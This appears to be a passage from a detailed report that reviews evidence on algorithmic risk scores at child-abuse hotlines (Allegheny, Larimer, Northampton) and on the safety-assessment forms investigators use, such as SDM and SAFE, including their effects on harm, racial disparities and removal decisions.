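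The county's web page describes the score as estimating the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years." The 2024 paper more accurately describes the target as safety problems so serious that a judge will order a removal. The county's wording equates removal with harm, which is the assumption critics doubt.

Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that the concern is valid, and their reply is a test against outside evidence. They linked the referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most of the county's children use. If the scores reflected only the habits of caseworkers and judges, you wouldn't expect them to have much to do with later injuries. The researchers compared children with a high-risk referral to other referred children, and included cancer as a check, because a parent's neglect doesn't cause it. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means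 no difference between the groups:

| Hospital visit after the referral | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide-related | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

If 10 percent of the other children had an injury visit, an odds ratio of 1.73 would mean that about 16 percent of the high-risk children did. So the scores have some connection with physical harm, and this is the best evidence that the model predicts more than the behavior of officials.

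The developers' further conclusion, that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only, seems too strong. For all children together, the cancer result is compatible with no relationship (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.95 to 1.61). But for non-Black children the cancer ratio is 1.68 (1.16 to 2.43), which is higher than their ratio for abusive injury. Cancer is rare, so this may be chance. It may also mean that high-risk children differ in other ways, such as how often they go to this particular hospital. Scores are also more strongly linked to injuries in general than to abusive injuries, which weakens the conclusion a little, since poorer children may simply have more accidents.

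Some of the same researchers published a hospital study in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2020. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), it covered 83,311 referrals of 47,305 children made before the AFST began, so screeners' reactions to scores could not have affected the results.

The developers also looked at deaths and near-deaths more than 50 days after a referral. Each extra point on the score was associated with an additional 0.074 cases per 1,000, so a score of 20 would correspond to about 1.4 more cases per 1,000 than a score of 1. The relationship is statistically solid, but even among children who score 20, these cases are far too rare to predict from the score which child will die or nearly die.

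In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agrees with Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, two ethicists it had consulted, that declining to use the most accurate measure of risk would itself raise ethical problems. This argument holds only if the model measures the right thing. A model can predict removals better than screeners do without being better at identifying children in danger, and odds ratios of 1.5 to 1.7 are low enough to allow for that difference.

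The harm from a mistaken score depends on what the agency does with high scores. The county also uses a model called Hello Baby to offer families three levels of early help. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a study of how AI designs can fail to fit their purpose, compares it with the hotline model and judges Hello Baby's design more feasible and better matched to its goals. A mistaken Hello Baby score might waste a place in a program, while a mistaken hotline score can send an investigator to a family's home.

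### Values in the design

Gerchick and colleagues obtained data and model weights from the county and studied the version in use in July 2021, a slightly updated version 2. They argue that many of the model's seemingly technical design choices are policy decisions made without democratic oversight. The developers had described one threshold for selecting variables in version 1 as "rather arbitrary."

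One such choice is to use the highest score in the household, which the researchers call treating families as "risky by association." When they applied the county's rules to the test data, 33 percent of Black households were labeled high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households, and household size didn't explain the gap. The developers generally measured accuracy for each child, but the county acts on one result per household. When the researchers measured it by household, the AUC was sometimes lower and the false-positive rate higher.

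There is still a reasonable case for using the highest score. Even before the AFST existed, the county required its staff to assess every child on a referral, and an average could hide a high-risk baby with three low-scoring siblings. But the county could have shown screeners each child's score, so they would at least know which child scored highest.

The researchers also object to the principle that more data is always better. The model uses juvenile probation records, and Black children named as alleged victims were almost three times as likely as white ones to have been on probation. When the researchers refitted the model without those records, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Leaving out the behavioral health records, which have drawn separate objections on disability grounds, also made little difference. But among people who matched on everything else in the model, those whose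 alleged perpetrator had a behavioral health record scored up to three points higher. Families who pay for private treatment probably don't appear in these records.

The model also includes variables that never expire, which the researchers call "marked in perpetuity." One records whether a person has ever been in the county jail, regardless of the charge or whether they were convicted. A father who spent a night there at nineteen still has the flag at forty, and nothing he does as a parent will remove it. About 65 percent of referrals involving Black households included someone with a jail record, compared with 40 percent of other referrals. Removing all the "ever" variables again lowered the AUC only slightly, to 0.737.

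Removing the probation records barely changed the AUC, but the share of probation-affected families labeled high-risk fell by more than 10 percent. The county could therefore choose between models that are about equally accurate overall but would lead to investigations of different families, and accuracy is no reason to prefer the one with the probation records. This seems to me the audit's strongest finding, but AUC averages over all scores, while the county's default investigations depend on the top three. A fuller test would compare precision and recall at scores of 18 and above.

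The researchers asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published.

### Other hotline models

Allegheny's 2024 paper lists Los Angeles County in California and Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado as users of similar decision aids. The list is more than two years old and doesn't come from those agencies, so they may not all still use one in 2026. Los Angeles screens calls with the SDM tools and uses its model to flag investigations that have already begun, so it isn't really a hotline model. Oregon also built a hotline model but dropped it in 2022.

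Larimer's display differs from Allegheny's in ways that bear on the ACLU's criticisms. *Better Together?* (2025), which reports a field experiment in Larimer, reproduces the workers' screen, which shows a score for every child on the referral, with the highest in large type. Below that, a chart gives the share of children at each score who were in foster care within two years. Unlike Allegheny's single score, this display lets a worker see which child a 17 belongs to and how often a 17 is followed by removal.

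The models also use different records. In 2016, researchers at the University of Southern California began a trial model for California that closely followed Allegheny's but used only child protection records. This avoids the jail and probation data but leaves the model with little information about families new to the agency. At least one Colorado county included the state's public benefits database, a type of record that Allegheny dropped in version 2. According to the ACLU researchers, the Colorado database has had systematic errors for decades.

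## What changes when screeners see a risk score

A model can rank families accurately and still change nothing, because hotline staff make the decisions. They may not look at the score, or they may follow it every time, including when it is wrong. If they override it in some cases, the tool's effect depends largely on which ones.

A model's AUC is the same however screeners use its scores, so to learn what a score does, researchers have to compare what happens to families with it and without it. Suppose one call is about a family that scores 19 because of a long history, but an investigator closed their last case a month ago and the caller reports nothing new. Another is about a baby with a bruised face, whose parents have just moved to the county and score 3. A screener who closes the first call and investigates the second has overridden the model twice, probably correctly both times. A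 screener who closes the second call because 3 is a low score has done worse than someone with no score.

### The Larimer County trial

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in Larimer County, Colorado, reported in *Better Together?* by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills. Most calls there go to teams of about five workers, who decide whether to investigate. Three or four teams meet every weekday morning, read out the caller's account, look up the family's history and talk until they agree. They send an investigator in about 30 percent of cases.

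From November 2020 to March 2022, the tool showed the teams a score for roughly half of families, chosen at random. For the other half, the same screen showed no score. Siblings shared an assignment, and families kept theirs if someone reported them again. The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

The score, from 1 to 20, predicts removal within two years. It is based on the family's past records, not on the current call, and the workers knew this. A chart on their screen showed the chance of removal as under 0.5 percent for a score of 1 and 48 percent for a score of 20, but they seem to have discussed only the score. Workers did not have to consult the tool. The teams' notes include a score for at least 73 percent of the children who had one, and some teams may have looked at a score without recording it.

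To measure harm, the researchers used statewide hospital and emergency room records, starting 30 days after each referral. They counted six kinds of visit that tend to accompany maltreatment and averaged them into a "harm index," measured in standard deviations (SD). They compared the two groups in full, whether or not the team had looked at the score.

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
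|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −6.9 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 13.7 | −1.6 (−12%) | 0.335 |
| Substance use or exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 (−34%) | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −0.2 (−16%) | 0.585 |
| *Harm index (all six)* | 0 | −0.05 SD | 0.046 |

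The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. All six kinds of visit fell, but only the combined index meets that standard. For injuries, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 6.5 fewer visits per 100 children, so the true fall could plausibly be 2 to 39 percent.

The January 2025 version of *Better Together?* reported a larger fall in injury visits, from 21 per 100 children to 15, or 29 percent. It used only the 3,431 children referred in the trial's first year, because the researchers could follow them for longer. They hadn't registered that choice in advance, and the February 2026 version leads with the full sample. The earlier version also called the fall "6 percentage points," which is a little misleading because a child with three injury visits counts three times.

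There are other reasons for caution. The researchers registered the six outcomes in advance but not the way of combining them. When they count distinct visits of these kinds instead, the fall is 13 percent (p = 0.10). A programming error also moved 80 children from the control group to the group with scores during the trial. Under the least favorable assumption about these children, the effect on the index shrinks to 0.04 SD (p = 0.10).

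The result may also depend on very few children. The score cut the share of children with extreme harm (the top 1 percent of the index) by about 60 percent, or roughly 20 children. Extreme harm ranged from 2.6 to 29 SD above average. If those 20 children would otherwise have averaged 5 SD, they alone would account for most of the 0.05 SD difference. Agencies most want to protect these children, but 20 is a small number to base a policy on.

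For 11 percent of the children assigned a score, the team tried to look it up but the tool was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about the same as the control group, as you would expect if seeing the score is what helped.

About 3.5 percent of children in the trial's control group were removed from their homes, and the sample was too small to detect even a fairly large change in that rate. The number of later hotline reports didn't clearly change either.

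### How children could be safer without more investigations

Teams investigated about 30 percent of families whether or not they had the score. The estimated difference is close to zero, plus or minus about four percentage points. Teams with the score didn't investigate high-scoring children more often than teams without it. In both groups, a child's chance of being investigated barely rose with the score.

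Screeners can have sensible reasons for departing from the score. The law requires them to send some allegations for investigation regardless of the family's history, and forbids investigating allegations that wouldn't amount to abuse or neglect. Many high-scoring families also already had an open case, and the county had in the previous year investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little.

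Grimon and Mills argue that the teams chose better among families with similar scores. Their main test compares later harm among children screened out with and without the score. Because assignment was random, the score and control groups faced the same danger at the start. Nobody investigated the screened-out children after that first referral, so any difference in their later harm should come from which children the teams screened out. The harm index was 0.06 SD lower (standard error 0.033) for children screened out with the score, which suggests that the teams had picked safer children. Investigators, who didn't see the scores, also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the score group, compared with 6 percent in the control group.

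The change was largest for children who scored 20. Those screened out by teams that couldn't see the score later suffered harm almost 0.6 SD above average, compared with 0.1 SD above average for those screened out by teams that could (p = 0.07 for the difference). This is some of the most direct evidence on overrides at a hotline, and it supports the workers' decisions. Requiring teams to investigate every child who scored 20 would probably have helped Larimer little.

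The researchers suggest that a score helped teams choose even among families with the same score because it saved them the work of adding up a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new. When teams had a score, 63 percent of their notes mentioned siblings or custody, up from 59 percent without one, and 69 percent used words about time or urgency, such as "prior" and "new," up from 65 percent. Nearly all of the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those with "unclear" or a question mark in the notes. But word counts are weak evidence of what people were thinking, and the researchers acknowledge that any reminder of the family's history might have worked as well as the score did.

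If the screened-out children were safer than their counterparts in the control group, the investigated children must have started out in more danger than theirs. Teams screened out 70 percent of children and investigated 30 percent, so a difference of 0.06 SD among the screened-out children implies a difference of about 0.14 SD in the other direction among the investigated children. Yet harm fell by 0.05 SD across all children, which means the investigated children ended up slightly better off than their counterparts. Investigations would have had to remove all of that extra danger and a bit more.

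Investigations could be this effective, since they can lead to treatment for a parent or a safer home for the child. But the trial can't show that they are, because it randomized scores, not investigations. The margins of error are also wide enough that the true effects could be smaller and easier to explain.

### Race and income in the trial

Larimer County is 92 percent white, and only 170 of the children in the trial were Black. In the control group, Black children were 19 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was 43 points in the paper's main regression table (60 in its text). That gap almost disappeared when teams could see the score. Perhaps seeing a low score made workers reconsider families they would otherwise have investigated.

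I don't put much weight on this finding. Some groups in the comparison contain only about two dozen children. Across all scores, the estimated reduction in the gap is 13 points with a standard error of 11, which is compatible with no change. The preregistered version of the low-score analysis doesn't show a clear reduction either.

The evidence on gaps in health is similar. Without the score, the harm index was higher for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls. The point estimates imply that the score shrank those gaps by 55 to 82 percent, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result for the four groups together. The researchers have since traced that result to a software error and corrected it.

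The researchers also simulated a county in which the model alone chose which 30 percent of children to investigate. It would have chosen significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did on their own. Fairness is therefore part of the case for leaving decisions with the workers, even if their treatment of Black families was the larger worry.

### A score available only in the morning

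In a large county in the western United States, the case management system could display a risk score in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones. This accidentally created something close to an experiment. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares how decisions changed in the two sessions, using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each pairing one person with one referral.

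When the score was available, teams screened in slightly fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the families they screened in to a less intrusive assessment. Decisions on higher-risk referrals didn't change, and the effects faded over time. The method accounts for constant differences between morning and afternoon calls, but its results would be misleading if those differences changed when the tool was introduced.

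As in Larimer, seeing a high score didn't lead workers to investigate more. The fading may also have affected the Larimer result. When Grimon and Mills divided the children into four equal groups by date of referral, they found similar benefits in the first three and none in the last. They attribute this to the last group having less time to appear in hospital records. That is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if workers paid less attention to the tool as it became familiar.

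### Before and after in Allegheny County

In Allegheny, the highest scores also trigger a default investigation, which only a supervisor can override. The county introduced the tool for all its discretionary (GPS) reports at once, so researchers have had to compare families reported before August 2016 with those reported after.

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compares about 31,000 children from the 19 months before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. It uses an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and looks for a break from it. It counts an investigation as accurate if it led to further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days, and a screen-out as accurate if no one reported the child again within 60 days.

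By these measures, investigations became more accurate, though part of the gain wore off. The gain lasted longer for white children than for Black children. Screen-outs may have become slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged four to six. The share of children investigated stopped falling.

The result for four-to-six-year-olds shows the weakness of a before-and-after design. The county used to make a home visit to any family with a child under seven before closing a report. It lowered that age to four when it introduced the AFST. Either change could have affected these children, as the evaluators acknowledge.

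In a later study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan examined 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, about half of which involved a Black child. They asked whether the gap between referrals involving a Black child and those involving only white children (or white children and children of other races) changed when the tool was introduced.

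| Gap between Black and white referrals | Before the AFST | Change afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in, all referrals | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Screened in, similar referrals with the same score | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Screened in, scores of 18 to 20 | about 9 points | −6.0 points |
| A child removed within three months | 3.7 points | −1.9 points |

The estimated changes in screening are fairly precise because there were so many referrals. The 3.3-point fall has a standard error of 0.7. Again, something else might have narrowed the gap in those years. For removals, the researchers could check this against reports of abuse (CPS reports), which the score can't affect because the county must always investigate them. With this check, the estimate for removals barely changed, to 1.7 points, but its standard error rose to 0.9, so it is only marginally significant.

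The gap in investigation rates between Black and white families narrowed most among high-scoring families, where the default applies. This seems to be at least partly because screeners sent more high-scoring white families to investigation, since the tool mainly raised investigation rates at the top of the scale. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that fewer Black families are investigated. The overall gap later widened again, while the reduction among high-scoring families lasted.

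The extra investigations came with a drop in both kinds of screening error. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a screen-out as a mistake if the county placed a child from that referral in foster care within six months. Such mistakes fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of white referrals and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of Black ones. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18 percent for both groups. However, placement and confirmation are the agency's own decisions. For CPS reports, the share with no confirmed allegation rose over the same period, which is evidence against a general trend toward confirming more but also shows that confirmation rates can change a good deal for reasons unrelated to the score.

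### Where the studies of race disagree

The two before-and-after studies differ on how the tool affected racial disparities. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the tool did more to stop the decline in investigations for Black children, which suggests that more of them were investigated than if the earlier trend had continued. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a smaller gap between Black and white families. The results differ largely because the researchers made different assumptions about what would have happened without the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince projected the trend of a particular 19 months, while Rittenhouse and colleagues assumed that the gap would have stayed roughly as it had been for years. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no sign that the two groups were already converging in the earlier years, which gives their assumption some support.

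The two evaluations also disagree about consistency between screeners. The 2019 evaluation followed 11 screeners and found no significant change. The later one included 29 and found that their racial gaps became more alike, with fewer far from the average. The larger sample probably makes the second result more reliable, but some screeners with extreme gaps would have moved closer to the average by chance anyway.

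A 2022 study of the AFST by Cheng and colleagues gave the workers more of the credit for reducing racial gaps. As Rittenhouse and colleagues describe it, that study compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. Haim and Vaithianathan cite it as evidence that staff may deliberately soften the algorithm's recommendations. Its result is compatible with Rittenhouse's finding that the algorithm reduces racial gaps, because Rittenhouse's team compared screeners who had a score with screeners who didn't. Screeners who use a score could have a smaller racial gap than either the tool alone or screeners without a score.

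The two accounts point toward different policies. If workers' overrides keep the gap down, an agency should protect the freedom to override. In Allegheny, though, the gap shrank most where overriding is hardest. Rittenhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the default limits human bias. They also object that Cheng's comparison is purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to run alone. That objection is correct, but the comparison still matters to a county deciding how strong to make its defaults, because a stronger default brings the hotline closer to letting the tool decide alone.

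### What screeners do with a wrong score

For a time, a technical fault in Allegheny caused the tool to show some screeners incorrect scores, which made it possible to test whether screeners simply follow the score. A 2020 study of this period by De-Arteaga and colleagues found, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, that screeners' decisions had moved closer to the scores after the tool arrived, but that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

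The screeners presumably noticed that something didn't fit because they also had the caller's account and the family's records. That is encouraging for a county that relies on its staff to catch errors. But this check works for a glitch because the scores it produces conflict with the file. If a score is too high because a family has lived for years in a heavily policed neighborhood, it would not look wrong to screeners, since the file would reflect the same policing.

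Further analysis of the fault found no change in racial or socioeconomic disparities after screeners began using the tool, which conflicts with Rittenhouse and colleagues' report that disparities narrowed. It also found smaller disparities in the screeners' decisions than the algorithm alone would have produced, which is consistent with Cheng's result.

### How much each kind of evidence can bear

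The Larimer trial deserves the most weight on whether a score can make children safer. Random assignment rules out policy changes as an explanation for its results, which the Allegheny studies can't do as well, and its hospital records don't depend on what caseworkers decide. But it was a single trial in a mostly white county that screens in teams, and its main result is barely statistically significant. The Allegheny data are much more informative about effects on Black families, despite the weaker design, because they include tens of thousands of referrals involving Black children.

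Workers' accounts are most useful for explaining a result that other evidence has established. Supervisors in Larimer correctly recalled that the score summarized only a family's history, which makes it more believable that they used it as one fact among several. Workers there also said they hadn't consciously changed how they handled families without scores. They may well be right, but people are poor judges of their own habits, and only a comparison of outcomes could show whether their handling of those families changed.

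It also matters who did the research. Rhema Vaithianathan led the development of both the Allegheny and Larimer tools and co-wrote the studies of Allegheny's racial gaps and of morning scores. Grimon and Mills are independent of the developers, although their trial belongs to a wider research program that Vaithianathan helps lead. These ties don't make the findings wrong. The study of morning scores, for example, found small effects that faded, a result that does little to promote the tools.

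In a second randomized trial, workers responded differently. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a score in Northampton County on 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors saw the score alongside the usual case records when deciding which child-protection cases needed closer scrutiny. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and hardly changed for the rest. Fewer children had a later maltreatment report, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

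In Northampton, the score led to more intervention for the children it ranked highest, but in Larimer it didn't. The decisions differed, since Larimer's teams were choosing whom to investigate and Northampton's supervisors were overseeing child-protection investigations. An agency that wants to require investigations above a certain score can't cite Larimer's hospital results as support, because teams there were free to screen out cases that scored 20 and often did.

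## Judging immediate safety and deciding on removal

After a hotline screens in a report, an investigator visits the family and decides whether the children can stay at home that night. The hotline score doesn't help much with that decision because it mostly summarizes the family's history, and investigators in Allegheny and Larimer don't see it. Every state requires a risk or safety assessment during an investigation, according to Mathematica's *State Child Abuse and Neglect (SCAN) Policies Database Fact Sheets*. To judge immediate safety, investigators usually fill in a consensus-based form about what they see and hear at the home.

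### The SDM safety assessment

Iowa has used the SDM form since February 2022. Evident Change's *SDM Safety Assessment Post-Implementation Analysis* (2023), a review of the first year, describes the form's four parts. The investigator notes anything that makes a child especially vulnerable, such as being under six. The investigator then goes through a list of danger indicators (many states call them safety threats), which are behaviors or conditions that put a child in imminent danger of serious harm. If any apply, the investigator records the caregivers' protective capacities, such as their willingness to follow a plan, and the interventions that could control the danger.

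The last part is the decision, which follows a fixed rule. The children are "safe" if no danger indicator applies. They are "safe with plan" if at least one applies but in-home measures can protect all the children. They are "unsafe" if removal is the only way to protect one or more of them.

If the invented family from the first section lived in Iowa, the investigator would complete the form at the first visit, when the grandmother offers to move in. He would complete it again nine days later, when the grandmother has gone back to work and the investigator can't wake the mother.

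| Part of the form | First visit | Nine days later |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A child under six | A child under six |
| Danger indicators | The mother's drug use impairs her supervision | The same, and nobody is supervising the children |
| Protective capacities | The mother is willing to follow a plan; the grandmother can help | None available that day |
| Interventions | The grandmother moves in and locks up the pills | Nothing at home would work |
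| Result | Safe with plan | Unsafe |

A child's vulnerability affects whether a danger indicator applies, though it isn't part of the rule itself. Pills that endanger a toddler might not endanger a sixteen-year-old. The number of indicators doesn't matter, because one threat is enough in a safety assessment. Vial, Assink and colleagues (2020), in *Safety assessment in child welfare*, contrast this with risk assessment, where the accumulation of factors matters most.

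Workers find no danger on most visits. In Iowa's first year with the form, they initially found 85 percent of 33,239 families safe, 13 percent safe with a plan and 2 percent unsafe. The most common danger indicator was a caregiver's substance abuse, at 6 percent.

States also have rules about when caseworkers must complete the form and for which homes. Iowa's investigators have 24 hours from first contact to complete it. California's must go through the assessment before leaving a child at home but have two working days to finish the form, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *The Use of Safety and Risk Assessment in Child Protection Cases* (2021). If the parents live apart, North Carolina's caseworkers don't complete a form for a home with no allegation against it, but they must still visit and ask whether the child would be safe there, according to the North Carolina Department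 of Health and Human Services' *North Carolina SDM Safety Manual* (2025).

A finding of "safe with plan" depends on the quality of the plan. California requires a safety plan to describe each threat in words the family understands and to state what each person will do about it, how someone will monitor the plan and how long each measure will last. For this family, the plan might begin "Mom's pills make her sleep so deeply that she can't look after the baby," and then record the grandmother's promise to stay every night. If the plan had also given the date the grandmother was due back at work, the investigator could have arranged other help before then.

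In Iowa, workers chose monitoring or direct services for 59 percent of the families with a danger indicator, and help from relatives, neighbors or others for 49 percent. Workers recorded no specific protective capacity for 12 percent of the families they found safe with a plan.

### The SAFE model and Signs of Safety

North Dakota has used Action for Child Protection's Safety Assessment and Family Evaluation (SAFE) model since December 2020. North Dakota Children and Family Services' *North Dakota Safety Framework Practice Model* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of danger. Present danger is happening or about to happen when the worker arrives, and anyone can see it. Impending danger may not be visible at first but could have severe effects at any time in the near future.

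In the example, the drowsy mother and the pills would be a present danger, so the worker would agree on a short-term plan with the family that day. The worker would then gather information about how the parents and children function, how the parents discipline the children and what has happened before. The worker would compare this information with a list of 14 impending dangers. Action for Child Protection's *Tool 3B Impending Danger Threats & Danger Threshold Criteria Guide* (2025) gives examples of each, including a parent whose substance abuse keeps them from consistently meeting a child's basic needs.

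A problem on the list counts only if it crosses the "danger threshold." It must be observable, imminent, out of the family's control and likely to cause severe harm, and it must involve a vulnerable child. A worker's hunch or a parent's refusal to cooperate isn't enough. The threshold matters a good deal for poor families because one of the 14 dangers is a lack of resources for a child's basic needs, and the examples include having too little money.

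The two models define "unsafe" differently. In SAFE, children are unsafe if they are vulnerable to a danger that their parents can't or won't control, even if a safety plan allows them to stay at home. The family in the example would be "unsafe" in North Dakota but "safe with plan" in Iowa, so comparing the share of unsafe children in the two states would be meaningless.

Signs of Safety is a way of working with families rather than a test of whether a child is safe. The Capacity Building Center for States' *Showcase* (2017) classes it as a practice model, and SAFE and SDM as decision-making models. Vial and colleagues left it out of their comparison of safety tools because its purpose is to develop a safety plan. Wigan Council's *Signs of safety workbook*, from England, covers one of its techniques, an interview called My Three Houses, in which a child describes a house of worries, a house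 of good things and a house of dreams. The six-year-old might put his mother's sleeping in the first and his grandmother's visits in the second. An investigator could use those answers to complete the SDM or SAFE form, so an agency can combine Signs of Safety with a decision-making model.

### Which states use which

The most recent national count is from 2011. SACHS's *Review of Child Welfare Risk Assessments* (2012) reports a survey that year by Casey Family Programs, a foundation, in which 23 states used SDM, 17 used Action for Child Protection's model and 11 used Signs of Safety. Some states used more than one.

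State policies and manuals give a partial update. Besides Iowa and North Carolina, California uses SDM, and the Los Angeles County Department of Children and Family Services has updated its policy for version 3.5 of the safety tool. New Jersey also uses SDM, according to the New Jersey Department of Children and Families' *The Structured Decision Making System for Child Protective Services* (2019). Arkansas appears to as well, since a University of Arkansas at Little Rock training site carries Evident Change's *SDM Combined Assessment Procedure Manual* (2026). Alaska adapted its list of threats from Action for Child Protection's material, according to the Alaska Office of Children's Services' *Safety Threats Guide* (2010).

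Several other states use similar terms, but that doesn't prove they use SAFE. The Alabama Department of Human Resources' *Safety Assessment* (2021) and the Georgia Division of Family and Children Services' *19.11 Safety Assessment* both refer to present and impending danger. Kentucky uses SDM, but its Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *2.13 Structured Decision Making Safety and Risk Assessments* defines a threat as out of control, imminent and likely to have severe effects, much like SAFE's threshold. A state's choice of model may therefore matter less than how it defines its terms.

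### Why experts write the items

To build an actuarial safety tool, researchers would need to know which children were harmed soon after a visit. But serious harm within days is rare, and agencies try to prevent it whenever they expect it.

Suppose investigators visit 1,000 children, of whom 10 would be seriously hurt within a week if nobody acted. The investigators find 20 children unsafe, including 8 of those 10, and remove all 20. The 2 children they missed are hurt, so the records show harm to none of the 20 "unsafe" children and to 2 of the other 980. A model fitted to those records would associate the danger indicators with safety, although the investigators did well. Researchers can't fix this by leaving endangered children at home to see what happens.

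Developers therefore ask experienced people what to include. Child welfare workers and other experts consulted by Vial and colleagues pointed out that a Dutch tool lacked items on emotional abuse, on harm by people the parents don't protect the child from, and on psychiatric crises in a parent or child. The researchers added items on all three.

Experts don't always agree on which threats a safety tool should include. The seven tools in Vial's comparison, five of them American, list 53 different threats, and about half of these appear in only one tool. Nine appear in at least four, including sexual abuse, domestic violence and a caregiver's refusal to let the worker see the child. Only three of the tools' guidelines define "immediate," and one of those definitions extends to 60 days. Two workers could reach different answers about the same child just because they are considering different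 periods of time.

### Do workers agree, and do their findings predict harm?

Vial and colleagues found only three studies of whether different workers reach the same answers with a safety tool. Bartelink and colleagues (2017) found low to fair agreement on the items of a Dutch tool called LIRIK and moderate agreement on its overall result. In a 2019 study of another Dutch tool, Vial's team found moderate or better agreement on most items and on the result. Orsi, Drury and Mackert (2014) found low to substantial agreement on the items of several American tools.

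Labels like these usually refer to kappa, a measure of how far agreement exceeds chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly call 0.41 to 0.60 moderate. When danger is uncommon, two workers can reach moderate agreement and still often disagree about which families are in danger. Suppose they assess the same 100 families and each finds danger in 15, about Iowa's rate. If they agree on 86 families, their kappa is 0.45, but only 8 of the 15 families in which one worker finds danger are also on the other's list.

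There is even less evidence on whether safety findings predict harm. Researchers have compared them with new maltreatment within 60 days, with children's return to foster care, and with the family's result on a risk assessment. Vial and colleagues conclude that none of these comparisons clearly shows how good a safety tool is. Maltreatment on day 50 may come from a danger that didn't exist on the day of the visit, and a good safety plan may prevent the harm a worker correctly foresaw. A better test would compare the worker's finding with a separate, thorough assessment of the child's safety at the same time, but Vial and colleagues knew of no study that had done this.

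### Common failures and how to find them

Iowa's records show how often workers depart from the procedure, but not whether they judged safety correctly. An agency can find many of these departures by searching a database, but someone usually has to read the case file to learn what went wrong.

Workers sometimes complete the form after they have made the decision. This risks what NCWCIA calls confirmation bias, the tendency to collect information that supports a view one already holds. Iowa's workers completed an initial form for 99 percent of investigations, but only 51 percent of those forms were completed on the day of first contact. Another 12 percent were completed six or more days later, and 5 percent before the worker had met the family. A reviewer can compare the dates of the visit, the form and any removal, then check the notes from that day to see whether the worker had already identified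 the danger.

Evident Change found that 77 percent of investigations with a removal had a form completed within five days of the removal, up from 55 percent in 2019. This is probably an improvement, but the count includes forms completed after the removal, which can't have guided the decision.

Misread thresholds are harder to detect because the form may look normal. Evident Change suspects that some workers tick the indicator for unmet needs when the family's main problem is poverty. In the invented visit, the house had little food, but that isn't an imminent danger if the grandmother can go shopping that afternoon. The mistake could be serious, since 29 percent of investigations with this indicator led to a removal. A second reader can look for such errors by completing a blank form from the case notes, using the written definitions, and comparing it with the original.

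Some errors come from the form or its software. Workers marked 73 families as "safe" despite a danger indicator, which the rule doesn't allow, and Evident Change thinks a programming error may be the cause. Workers also recorded a protective capacity for every family with a danger indicator, probably because some of them chose "other" to mean "none."

Another failure is an "unsafe" finding with no removal. In Iowa, 76 percent of investigations with an initial "unsafe" finding led to a removal. In the rest, about 180 families, the children apparently stayed at home. A reviewer would check whether the family's situation had changed, the worker had misunderstood "unsafe", or a judge had disagreed. For instance, if a grandmother arrived to help an hour after the worker completed the form, the children could reasonably stay, but the worker should have completed a new form.

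Removals without a recorded threat are the most worrying for families. Of the 1,300 investigations that led to a removal, 22 percent began with a "safe" finding and 11 percent had no safety assessment at all. Workers later recorded an "unsafe" finding for only 33 of the 287 families they had first found safe. For the other 254, Evident Change couldn't tell what information had guided the removal. A reviewer should compare the form with the case notes and court filings. If those records describe a clear danger, the worker may just have failed to update the form. If they don't, the agency may have removed a child without good reason.

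Before Iowa adopted the SDM form, between 34 and 39 percent of removals followed a "safe" finding, so findings and removals now match more often. The share of investigations leading to removal fell from 5.9 percent in 2018 to 4.0 percent in 2020, before the form existed, and was 3.9 percent in the form's first year, so these figures don't show that the form reduced removals. Evident Change, which makes the tool, did the analysis without a comparison group. It cautions that the analysis can't replace an evaluation of the form's impact, and that the pandemic, staffing or changes in the law may explain some of the differences.

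### The agency's finding and the court's order

An "unsafe" finding is the agency's judgment, and a judge can disagree with it. In an emergency, a child may be removed before anyone knows much about the family. The Washington State Department of Children, Youth, and Families' *Safety Threshold* explains that removal is often the only protection available at that point. In North Dakota, a worker who wants an out-of-home safety plan prepares an affidavit, and the court decides whether to grant custody to the local agency. An in-home plan there is a written arrangement between the parents and the worker.

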